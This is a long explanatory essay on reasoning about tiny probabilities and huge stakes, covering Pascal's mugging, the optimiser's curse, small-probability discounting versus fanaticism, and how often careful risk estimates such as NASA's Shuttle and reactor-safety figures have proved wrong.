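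An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, a chance of one in a million per century. Surveys costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent one. If such an impact would kill everybody, the surveys saved, in expectation, about one life for every $10,000, plus a 10-billionth of humanity's future. International aid saved a life for about $1,000. The surveys were as cost-effective as that aid if all future people together matter ten times as much as everyone alive today, which is a modest assumption if humanity has a long future.

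Shulman turned this into a mock proof that the world is doomed. If humanity has a good chance of a long and populous future, then tracking asteroids was immensely cost-effective. The thin-tailed prior implies that no charity is immensely cost-effective, so humanity does not have a good chance of such a future. We should not be able to infer the end of civilisation from a rule of thumb about charities, so something in the argument must be wrong.

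Kaas also works through a prior on the cautious side of the dividing line. He measures charities by the lives they save per million dollars. Every charity saves at least ten, and the share that save X or more falls as 1/X^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves 1,000 lives or more, and one in a million saves 100,000 or more. Nearly all of those million charities are obviously not contenders. A donor who could narrow them down to a list of 100 that included one saving 100,000 lives would save an expected 1,000 lives per million dollars, as good as the best aid. Evidence often narrows the possibilities far more than that. People who run into a friend in a foreign city recognise the face within seconds, although the odds against the meeting may have been billions to one.

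Karnofsky replied that he agreed with Kaas's title and always had. He was criticizing charities that give no strong argument that their work will make a difference and rely on the idea that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. He added that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, not about the number of lives at stake. Helping one person also has some small chance of enormous effects later, so the true gap between two charities may be much smaller than the gap between their estimates.

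After this exchange, the two sides disagreed about little except how strong an argument must be. Kaas also rejects the idea that one must support the first charity to name a large enough number. Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute that paid for Kaas's essay, wrote under the GiveWell post that he had repeatedly told colleagues to stop making "small probability of large impact" arguments. Kaas warns that if analysts have already lowered their estimate because it looked too good to be true, anyone who shrinks it again counts the same prior twice.

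### The leverage penalty

None of this justifies refusing the stranger for every number he might name. To justify that, we would need a prior probability for his claim that falls as fast as his numbers rise, and a reason to hold that prior besides wanting to keep the five dollars.

A common approach gives complicated hypotheses lower priors, halving the probability for each extra bit (yes-or-no choice) needed to specify them. A hypothesis of 20 bits starts at about one in a million. *Pascal's Muggle* explains why this stops a mugger only when the stakes he claims are small enough. If he promises to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), a listener can reply that his story about powers from outside our world takes more than 332 bits to specify, which puts its probability below one in a googol. But he can promise a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros) with hardly any more complication, which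 raises the stakes enormously and leaves the probability about the same.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for a small prior. If one person decides the fate of N others, somebody who doesn't yet know which of these people they are should put their chance of being the one who decides at about 1/N. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. A 1/N chance of saving N lives saves about one life in expectation, so the mugger gains nothing by raising N.

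Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that even overwhelming evidence could not overcome a prior this small. He imagined the mugger tearing open the sky to reveal a console with a button that would save a googolplex lives. The listener would see this and still not believe the offer. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about a googol bits of evidence, far more than a person could take in during a lifetime, and a hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. A rule for dealing with muggers should not also settle questions in physics, but this one would make the listener reject a colleague's new equations for dark energy, however well they fitted the telescope data, if they implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

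A partial answer is that strong evidence can still justify paying the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest. The probability that he is honest then rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, so the expected number of lives saved is a billion, whatever the value of N. The listener should therefore pay. This is sensible behaviour, but the listener pays while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying, which Yudkowsky found suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that he had been wrong to choose such a tiny prior, but he had no better prior to suggest than one combining a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

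The penalty matters much less for claims about humanity's actual future. Yudkowsky put that future, very loosely, at 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, which might depend on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. The prior chance of being one of those humans is around 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior, and people get far more than that by looking around the room and seeing that they are on Earth. So someone can ignore the stranger because of the leverage penalty and still take the threat of an asteroid seriously.

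The penalty also rests on a single theory of how people should reason about their own place in the world. Kaas points out that the mugging problem returns for anyone who treats doubt about that theory as an ordinary probability. Even a 1% doubt would limit the penalty to a factor of 100, and the mugger can name stakes large enough to outweigh that.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how hard it is to choose a prior that falls steeply enough. Pascal first proposes a probability that falls in proportion to the number of days of bliss promised. The mugger then introduces a boss who, for any promise of *x* days, will send 2ˣ other muggers with the same promise. Pascal's expected return becomes infinite again. He can switch to a probability that falls exponentially, but he admits that his only reason for doing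 so is that it lets him keep his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan's own solution leaves the prior unchanged. They argue that if bliss by magic is possible at all, Pascal is just as likely to get it by refusing, perhaps from another figure in the alley, so the two possibilities cancel, as do the remote risks of dropping a pencil and of not dropping it. Yudkowsky had dismissed replies of this kind because the mugger's claim would make the two probabilities unequal. In a footnote, Hiller and Hasan give a good reason to think that the claim makes refusing the better choice. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little use for a wallet, so a person who asks for one is probably an ordinary mugger. A mugger with a better excuse for needing the money would be harder to dismiss.

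*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken, on the grounds that refusing him is obviously not irrational. It concedes that a prior that penalises large claims would still allow some long-shot gambles.

### Expected values that never settle

An agent can run into infinite sums without meeting a mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent in an environment it doesn't understand. The agent picks a number, the environment returns another number, and the agent values some results more than others. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule (one that a computer program could follow) that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities may be tiny, but they must stay above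 a computable floor. The values have no upper limit and grow at least as fast as some computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected value of any number that the agent hasn't tried yet is undefined. The proof lists all the programs in order and defines B(*n*) as the largest result that any of the first *n* gives. For any function that a program could compute, B(*n*) is larger at infinitely many values of *n*. The lower bound on the probabilities is computable, so the values outgrow the shrinking probabilities infinitely often. Each time, there is a rule whose value multiplied by its probability is at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

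So if the agent's values are computable, its expected values converge only if there is a limit to how good or bad things can get. Without such a limit, the agent can't compare any two untried options, however mundane. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result and lists some ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is to limit utility, and another is to consider fewer hypotheses. A leverage penalty strong enough to make the sums converge would have to violate the floor condition, by letting some probabilities fall below any floor a program could compute.

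The theorem is about an ideal reasoner who considers every computable possibility, so the problem of infinite sums doesn't arise for a donor comparing a dozen charities.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if nobody exaggerates and each of the donor's 12 estimates is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high. An estimate can rank first because the option is good or because the estimate is too high, so picking the top one favors overestimates as well as good options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

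*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, quotes an example in which three options are all really worth 0 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

The expected disappointment shrinks if one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out a mistake in their simulation. When the true values were one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22. When they were two apart, it was 0.21, not 0.05. The paper's general conclusion still held, but two specialists writing about overconfidence in calculations had published numbers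 that understated the disappointment.

Their remedy is the same as Karnofsky's: combine each estimate with a prior, and choose by the adjusted values. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the adjustment lowers them without changing their order, so the donor picks the same charity but expects less from it. *The optimizer's curse* is a problem with the forecast of how well the choice will turn out. It isn't about choosing badly, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a 2026 post of that name.

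The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label that is off by a random amount. One label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine may be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. Choosing the highest estimate unfairly favors speculative ones, because they can be much further off and only overestimates reach the top.

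### A simulation of ranked threats

Lists of threats to humanity's survival are an obvious place to look for the curse. In June 2026 the blogger titotal, whose earlier introduction to the subject Gelman recommends, simulated how somebody might draw up such a list.

In titotal's simulation, an imaginary researcher estimates how likely each of 100 threats is to cause extinction. The true probabilities follow a fat-tailed power law, set so that a threat ten times as probable is ten times as rare. The least likely threat has a probability of one in 10 million. The researcher's estimates are right on average in order of magnitude, but about a third are off by more than a factor of 100. The researcher picks the threat with the highest estimate, and the program repeats this several thousand times.

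In the median run, the estimate for the top threat was more than 50,000 times too high. That threat typically appeared to have a one-in-100 chance of causing extinction, when the true chance was closer to one in a million. In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat at 6.64% when the true figure was 0.00002%.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. The largest of 100 random errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Here a standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so the largest error inflates a threat's estimated probability by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. Differences in true probability can do little to offset that, because nine threats in ten are within a factor of ten of the minimum.

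titotal then changed the settings one at a time. With ten threats the median overestimate fell to about 1,000, and with 1,000 threats it rose to about a million. Each extra order of magnitude of error multiplied it by roughly 100. Making the tail of the power law thinner had little effect, and making it somewhat fatter reduced the overestimate without removing it. Even a researcher who underestimated every threat by a factor of 1,000 still ended up with a top estimate at least ten times too high. To get rid of the effect, titotal had to combine a very fat tail, only ten threats, smaller errors and a strong bias towards optimism.

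Another version drew all the true probabilities from the same distribution but gave 50 "grounded" threats errors of one order of magnitude and 50 "speculative" threats errors of two. At the median, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal notes that this illusory gap is bigger than the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war in Toby Ord's published estimates.

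This is a blogger's model, and nobody can check its priors, because humanity has never gone extinct and so there is no record of how probable such threats are. titotal acknowledges this, and expects that if the argument is wrong, the power law will be the reason. Power laws fit the sizes of earthquakes and the death tolls of terrorist attacks, at least over part of their range, but each of those is a single kind of danger, and the model compares different kinds. The model also treats errors as independent, although researchers read one another's work. titotal thinks allowing for this would probably make the curse milder. The post had no comments from readers, so the only objections it answers are titotal's own.

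One difficulty is that the model ranks a different threat first on nearly every run, while real lists keep putting the same few threats at the top. titotal answers that the people who write those lists influence one another and could all have inherited the same early mistake. They could also agree because the evidence supports their ranking, and the model can't show which explanation is right.

The result depends mostly on the prior, as it did in Karnofsky's formula. On titotal's settings, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%. Someone who accepts that prior will naturally conclude that an estimate of 1% is a mistake, but someone who thinks that a few such threats exist will not.

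The median also overstates how far a decision-maker should cut the estimate. Expected value depends on the average, which includes the rare cases where the threat is real. Under the model's assumptions, a threat with an estimate of 1% has a median true probability of about one in 3 million, but an average of about one in 85,000. The decision-maker should therefore divide the estimate by about 850, which is still a drastic cut.

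That corrected figure is a tiny probability that rests on a single argument, so the formula for argument error applies to it too. Suppose that a reader is 90% sure of titotal's model and would otherwise accept the estimate of 1%:

(0.9 × 1/85,000) + (0.1 × 1/100) ≈ 1/1,000

The reader's new estimate is about one in 1,000, a tenth of the original. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the model is wrong.

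## Whether a rational agent may simply ignore small probabilities

The sceptic who was 99% sure that a donor's argument was worthless still ended up with a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. That figure already accounts for the sceptic's doubts, so the same doubts are no reason to lower it further. But many people would say that one in 100 million is close enough to zero to ignore.

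The claim that a rational agent may treat a tiny probability as zero is about how to choose, and it is meant to hold even when the probability is exactly right. People often confuse it with discounting a probability because the argument behind it may be wrong, which is a change in what one believes. For example, a ticket in a fair billion-ticket lottery has a known one-in-a-billion chance of winning, but someone who ignores chances that small won't pay a penny for it, whatever the prize.

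### Where to put the threshold

*Small-probability discounting* is a decision rule that treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, traces the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule offers a solution to the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if heads comes up on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although every payout is finite. A player who ignores chances below one in 10,000 stops counting after 13 flips and values the game at about 13.

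The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at one in 10,000. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains that this was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet proposed one in 144,768 on similar grounds. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure. He thought that different people could reasonably set different thresholds.

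Monton's case for a threshold is that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well on average over a very large number of bets, but nobody lives long enough to be likely to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. But countless people make moral choices, and Wilkinson thinks that if they all take long shots, some will eventually succeed.

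Whether a rational agent may ignore small probabilities depends on how small they are. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Satan offering humanity the toss of a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads creates an enormous number of happy planets. The chance of at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. If heads creates enough planets, accepting every toss maximises expected value, but it almost certainly leads to a billion years of agony.

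The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that people can't work out probabilities with unlimited precision, so any rule for people to follow must allow a margin of error. Everyone agrees that one may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, and with a margin of error, one may also ignore an outcome with a probability very slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need its own margin of error, and so would the next, until people could ignore everything. In a choice with finitely many possible outcomes, Smith's preferred version can also set the threshold for ignoring outcomes below the probability of the least likely one, so it wouldn't stop anyone from paying Pascal's mugger.

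### Small risks add up

Suppose that a government ignores probabilities below one in a million. The country has a thousand chemical plants, and each has an independent 5-in-10-million chance of a disaster this year. Each risk is half the threshold, so the government ignores all of them. But the chance of at least one disaster is about

1,000 × (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the threshold. If a disaster would kill a million people, the government is ignoring about 500 expected deaths a year.

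The same thing can happen to a single risk, because we can describe it in many ways. In the interview, Kosonen considers the chance that a pandemic causes an existential catastrophe between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. Toby Ord has put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over a century. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the average risk per hour is about one in 26 million. Ignoring the risk in every hour because it is so small would, as Kosonen says, be mad. Buffon's threshold has the same fault, because a man who ignores a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each day ignores a 3.6% chance of dying within the year.

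*Tail discounting* avoids this by applying the threshold to the whole range of outcomes. The agent orders them from worst to best and ignores both ends, for example the worst and the best millionth of the probability. All the ways for a pandemic to cause a catastrophe are close together in this order, and their combined probability of one in 30 is far too large to ignore. The ignored ends can still be used to break ties, which answers Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 objection that simpler thresholds lead people to violate dominance principles. A free lottery ticket can't leave anyone worse off and might make them rich, but under a simple threshold it is worth the same as no ticket.

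Tail discounting has the odd result that whether to fund a project can depend on how likely its goal is to come about anyway. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) describes research with a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of leading to 10²⁷ happy lives. A tail discounter ignores that chance and gives the money to a malaria charity that will save a thousand people. But if there is already a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will come about without the research, the best outcome is no longer improbable enough to ignore. The tail discounter then funds the research, although it is no more likely to succeed than before.

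Barrett therefore leans towards ignoring tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. This brings back the adding-up problem when many people each make a small contribution. In Kosonen's example, many separate defence systems could fire at an approaching asteroid. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but if enough of them fire, one probably will. Firing is a small burden for each operator, so if they all ignore tiny chances of making a difference, none of them will fire and the asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth.

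The problem also arises when one person makes several choices in a row. Barrett gives an example of this problem, which Pietro Cibinel raised in 2023. In it, someone who ignores chances of 5% or less is certain to receive $1 million, but can swap this for a 95% chance of the million plus a guaranteed $50. Because they ignore the 5% chance of losing the million, they will pay a little for the swap. For the same reason, they will pay for a second swap, to a 90% chance plus $100. Going back to the certain million would now raise their chance by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so they pay for that too. They have paid three times to end up where they started, which philosophers call a money pump.

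Kosonen also found money pumps for tail discounting. In Barrett's illustration, there is a 10% chance that two boxes are both winners. If they are, the risky box has an even chance of holding $1 million or nothing, and the safe box holds $1,000. If they aren't, the risky box holds $20 and the safe box $10. At first, the chance of getting the million is only 5%, so a person with the same threshold ignores it and pays for the safe box. Once they learn whether the boxes are winners, they prefer the risky box in either case and pay again to switch.

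### The case for fanaticism

These problems have led some philosophers to accept fanaticism, the view that no probability is too small to matter if the stakes are high enough. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, but some arguments for fanaticism don't assume that theory.

Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* retells a story by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The devil visits somebody with a year to live and offers a trade: a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, and immediate death otherwise. The person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous chance, then 1,000 years, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to enjoy 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves the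 person better off, the last gamble must be better than the year the person started with.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion must say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance. Barrett accepts this and argues that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, but a few grains are not a heap. Similarly, no single step seems to make a chance negligible, although a chance of one in 10²¹ clearly is. This is a fair reply, and even Wilkinson says that rejecting the principle behind the steps might seem a small sacrifice.

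Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about things that nobody can affect. Barrett's version has five equally likely cases, and its numbers count happy lives. "Elsewhere" could be a distant planet or ancient Egypt.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
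| Long shot plus elsewhere | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing plus elsewhere | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the last two rows, both options are equally likely to reach any total from 1 to 5, but only the long shot can go higher. An option that is at least as likely to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, *stochastically dominates* the other. Under nearly all decision theories, the dominant option is the right choice. The choice doesn't affect what happens elsewhere, so it seems the long shot should also be better without the "elsewhere" row. The chance here is 20%, but a table with more columns gives the same result for any probability, however tiny.

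The two principles in this argument are to choose whatever stochastically dominates and to disregard what one can't affect. Barrett replies with Jeffrey Russell's result that these principles contradict each other in some versions of the St. Petersburg game, so a fanatic can't hold both without exceptions either.

Fanatics can be money-pumped too. They value a St. Petersburg ticket above any prize it could pay. A fanatic holding one will pay a little to swap it for a ticket whose prizes are all slightly larger, then, after seeing what the new ticket has won, pay any finite sum to get the old one back. Barrett considers this worse than the discounters' money pumps because the loss has no limit. But it requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, which nobody could actually offer, while discounters can lose money with just two boxes.

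### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney concludes that full fanaticism and its complete opposite are both irrational, and that people may hold a range of attitudes in between. The case against fanaticism is a St. Petersburg money pump like the one above.

The complete opposite of fanaticism is the view that a large enough sure benefit always beats a small enough change in probability, whatever the stakes. Someone with this view might always save one life for certain rather than change any probability by one in a million. Suppose there are a million equally likely ways the world could be, with a million people safe in each, and a trade would save one extra person in all of them but kill a million people in one. The person accepts this trade a million times, with the deaths falling in a different possible world each time. Each possible world has then gained a million people and lost a million,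 so nothing has changed, even though the person counted every trade as an improvement.

This is the chemical-plant problem again, and tail discounting avoids it only by taking small changes in probability seriously when the outcome is already fairly likely. For example, someone who works to prevent nuclear war is slightly reducing a risk that is already substantial, so a tail discounter has no grounds for ignoring the reduction just because it is small.

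Tarsney permits people to put a ceiling on utility, so that each extra life counts for less as the total approaches the ceiling. Barrett objects that this can be worse than fanaticism. Suppose 10 billion people almost certainly exist, which is already close to the ceiling, but there is a one-in-10¹⁸ chance that only one person does. A ceiling could make it better to add one life in the nearly empty world than 10⁶⁰ lives in the full one. Tarsney also permits people to leave some comparisons between long shots and sure things undecided, provided they don't make a series of choices that makes them worse off than they needed to be. Tarsney admits that this allows so many attitudes that it may give too little guidance.

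### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney answers that in many real choices the permitted attitudes lead to the same action because of *background uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how much good or bad there is in parts of the world that a choice can't affect. It has the same effect as the "elsewhere" row in the table.

For example, one donor can save one life for certain, and another can take a chance *p* of saving an astronomical number. Both care about the total value of the world, including everyone who has ever lived, and neither knows that total to within a billion lives. Pick any level that the total might reach. Saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by less than one life, which has a chance of roughly one in a billion. The long shot, if it succeeds, takes the total past the level from almost anywhere below it,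 so it makes the difference with a chance of roughly *p*. The long shot is therefore better if *p* is more than about one in a billion. In general, it stochastically dominates when

*p* > (sure benefit) ÷ (spread of the background uncertainty)

The spread here is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of what the rest of the world might be worth. The uncertainty must also have fat tails, or the reasoning fails for extremely high and low levels.

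A billion lives is a low figure for the spread. Tarsney points out that we don't know how many animals have ever lived, or whether their lives were good on average, which makes the spread much larger. The conclusion then applies to anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, including people with a ceiling on utility and tail discounters. It covers many ordinary long shots, such as voting in a national election.

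Preventing extinction is a closer case. According to GiveWell, $3,500 given to one of the best health charities saves about one life. Tarsney estimates the chance that the same money, spent on preventing extinction, would secure a future in which humanity achieves most of its potential. The estimate assumes that humanity has a one-in-100 chance of achieving this if it survives the century. The result is about one in 700 trillion on cautious assumptions and about one in 300 billion on more hopeful ones. Tarsney's threshold, which counts animals, lies between the two. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour spending the money on preventing extinction, but the cautious estimate alone doesn't support this.

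When a probability is below the threshold, people may still refuse to make a sacrifice because of it. For example, there is a tiny chance that someone without symptoms is carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity. If the future at stake is large enough, maximizing expected value might require that person never to visit a restaurant again. Stochastic dominance doesn't require this, because the chance is too small relative to what the person would give up.

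The argument assumes that what matters is total value, summed across everyone who ever lives. Barrett's preferred rule depends only on the difference a person makes, so uncertainty about ancient animals has no effect on it. However, the rule sometimes selects a stochastically dominated option. But it is also strange for a donor to be more willing to take long shots because nobody knows how well prehistoric fish lived, and people who find this harder to accept than choosing a dominated option have a reason to prefer Barrett's rule.

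### Whether doubt can set the threshold

None of these thresholds depends on where a probability came from. One in a billion counts the same whether it comes from the rules of a lottery or a guess about the physics of the far future. Doubt about the argument behind an estimate might seem to offer a better threshold, one that depends on how reliable the estimate is.

The chance of a flaw does limit how small a probability an argument can support, as it did for the engineers' one in a billion. If the chance of a flaw alone adds one in 100,000 to the probability, an analyst can reasonably stop refining a model whose own estimate is far smaller. The limit would be higher for a less reliable model. A fair lottery has no such limit, and someone with a thousand tickets has a thousand times the chance of someone with one. Unlike Buffon's threshold, this limit depends on how often such models fail,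 which people can investigate.

But the analyst should then use one in 100,000, not zero. If the probability could be anywhere between zero and one in 100,000, that is no more reason to choose the bottom of the range than the top. If a single model produced the estimates for all thousand chemical plants, one mistake could make every estimate too low, and rounding them to zero would hide the mistake.

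When an estimate is alarming, the true probability may be closer to zero than to the estimate. If the argument for a donation is unsound, the donation may be as likely to do harm as good, in which case that possibility would add nothing to its expected value. But the argument might be sound, and larger stakes can make up for a small chance of that unless the sceptic trusts the argument less as the stakes rise. Lowering trust in this way is shrinkage, which changes the sceptic's belief and needs no threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

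*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes another rule that doesn't depend on how small a probability is, under which people set aside whatever they *know* won't happen and then maximise expected utility. A passer-by can plausibly know that the stranger has no magic powers without knowing that a particular lottery ticket will lose, so the rule would let someone dismiss the stranger and still buy the ticket. It would also let engineers who know that their machine is safe leave the disaster out of their calculations. Whether they know this depends partly on how often reports as careful as theirs turn out to be wrong.

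## How often careful arguments turn out to be wrong

Nobody records how often reports like the engineers' are wrong. Few such reports exist, and the disasters they cover are so rare that a flawed report will usually look as good as a sound one for as long as anyone is watching. People therefore have to estimate P(not A), the chance of a flaw, from error rates in work where mistakes are discovered.

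### Mistakes in published work

Ord and colleagues first looked at how often journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. They cite a 2007 study by Murat Cokol and colleagues, which found that journals had retracted 6.3 of every 100,000 articles in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Because top journals get closer scrutiny than the rest, Cokol's team also estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 articles if all of them were scrutinized as closely. That range made the one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the engineers' report look rather optimistic.

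The raw retraction rate is now about 30 times higher. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in December 2023 that journals had retracted more than 10,000 papers that year, a record, and that the rate for 2022 had passed two in 1,000. But most of the 2023 retractions came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was retracting papers with signs of faked peer review, so the increase does not mean that scientists have become 30 times as careless.

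Fraud probably inflated the older figure too. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, checked 2,047 retractions against other records, because some of the journals' own notices were misleading. They attributed 67% to misconduct and only 21% to error. But journals retract a paper only if somebody notices a serious flaw, so many honest errors are never counted. Nobody knows whether this undercount is larger or smaller than the inflation from fraud.

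Ord and colleagues used hospital drug errors to estimate how often people make mistakes in arithmetic. Across several studies, staff made a mistake in about 5% of drug administrations, and between 15% and 40% of those mistakes were in the dose. That gives a dose error rate of 1% to 2%, even though the calculations are simple and a mistake can kill. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, a report with 100 such calculations has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless, though, and nurses working long shifts are a poor comparison for physicists who have two years to check a result.

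Audits found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, counting any mistake, whether or not it affected the result anyone cared about. A study of samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports this as one in ten articles, but the 11% was a share of results, and an article can contain dozens. The paper then uses the one-in-ten figure as the chance that a collider's safety assessment is wrong.

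None of these rates can go directly into the formula. A report on a possible catastrophe may get far more checking than an ordinary paper, but it deals with something that has never happened, so no sick patient or failed experiment would reveal a mistake. Still, the rates make it hard to defend a chance of error as low as one in a million.

### Predicted and observed failures

Better evidence comes from cases where someone stated a small probability and there were later enough trials to test it. The best known is NASA's Space Shuttle. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman examined NASA's risk estimates in an appendix to the official investigation's report. He found that estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out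 that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman also reported a much simpler estimate by a safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about one in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might get it slightly below one in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 missions in all and lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, which is a rate of about one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

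As the shuttle programme was ending, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA recalculated the risk of past flights using what engineers had since learned. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) puts the risk at around one in ten for the early flights and around one in 90 for the last ones. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had yet recognised the main dangers. If one in ten is right, the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster had only about an 8% chance of all returning safely. Either the early crews were lucky or the new figure is somewhat too high, which is possible because it also rests on a model.

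The Shuttle managers' estimate was off by a factor of about 1,500, which shows how wrong a reassuring estimate can be. But people study it because two Shuttles were lost, and they rarely study reassuring estimates that held up, so we can't use this case to work out how often such estimates are wrong.

The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, by combining the probabilities of the sequences of equipment failures and human mistakes that could cause one. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that estimate implies about one core melt. There have been five major ones: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011.

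How strongly this counts against the study depends on how one counts the melts. If the study was right and the five melts were independent, the chance of seeing that many would be about one in 270. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, which leaves three separate accidents, and the chance of at least that many is 8%. The study also covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The United States has had one such melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which would happen more than a fifth of the time if the study was right.

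So the estimate may have been too low by a factor of a few, or about right. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Experience since then has supported that judgement. Fukushima also shows how this kind of calculation goes wrong. Multiplying the chances that each of several backup generators will fail gives a tiny number, but that number can't be trusted if one wave can flood them all.

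### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement, and later measurements show whether it was wide enough. In 1941 Raymond Birge, who compiled the best values of physical constants, gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error.

In *Not Normal* (2017), David Bailey compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. If errors followed a bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times more common than that, and the distribution had a fat tail. Medical researchers judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

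A margin of error is itself the conclusion of an argument. It describes how far off the result is likely to be if the researcher has thought of every important source of error. Researchers sometimes miss one, which is why large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since a typical measurement is still close to the truth, but it matters a great deal when someone calculates a one-in-a-billion probability from the far tail of a bell curve.

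One advantage of these comparisons over retraction rates is that they measure how wrong the answer was, not only whether someone made a mistake. But they cover quantities that many laboratories can measure again, and a reassuring estimate of a new danger can't be checked that way.

### Why testing can't establish one in a billion

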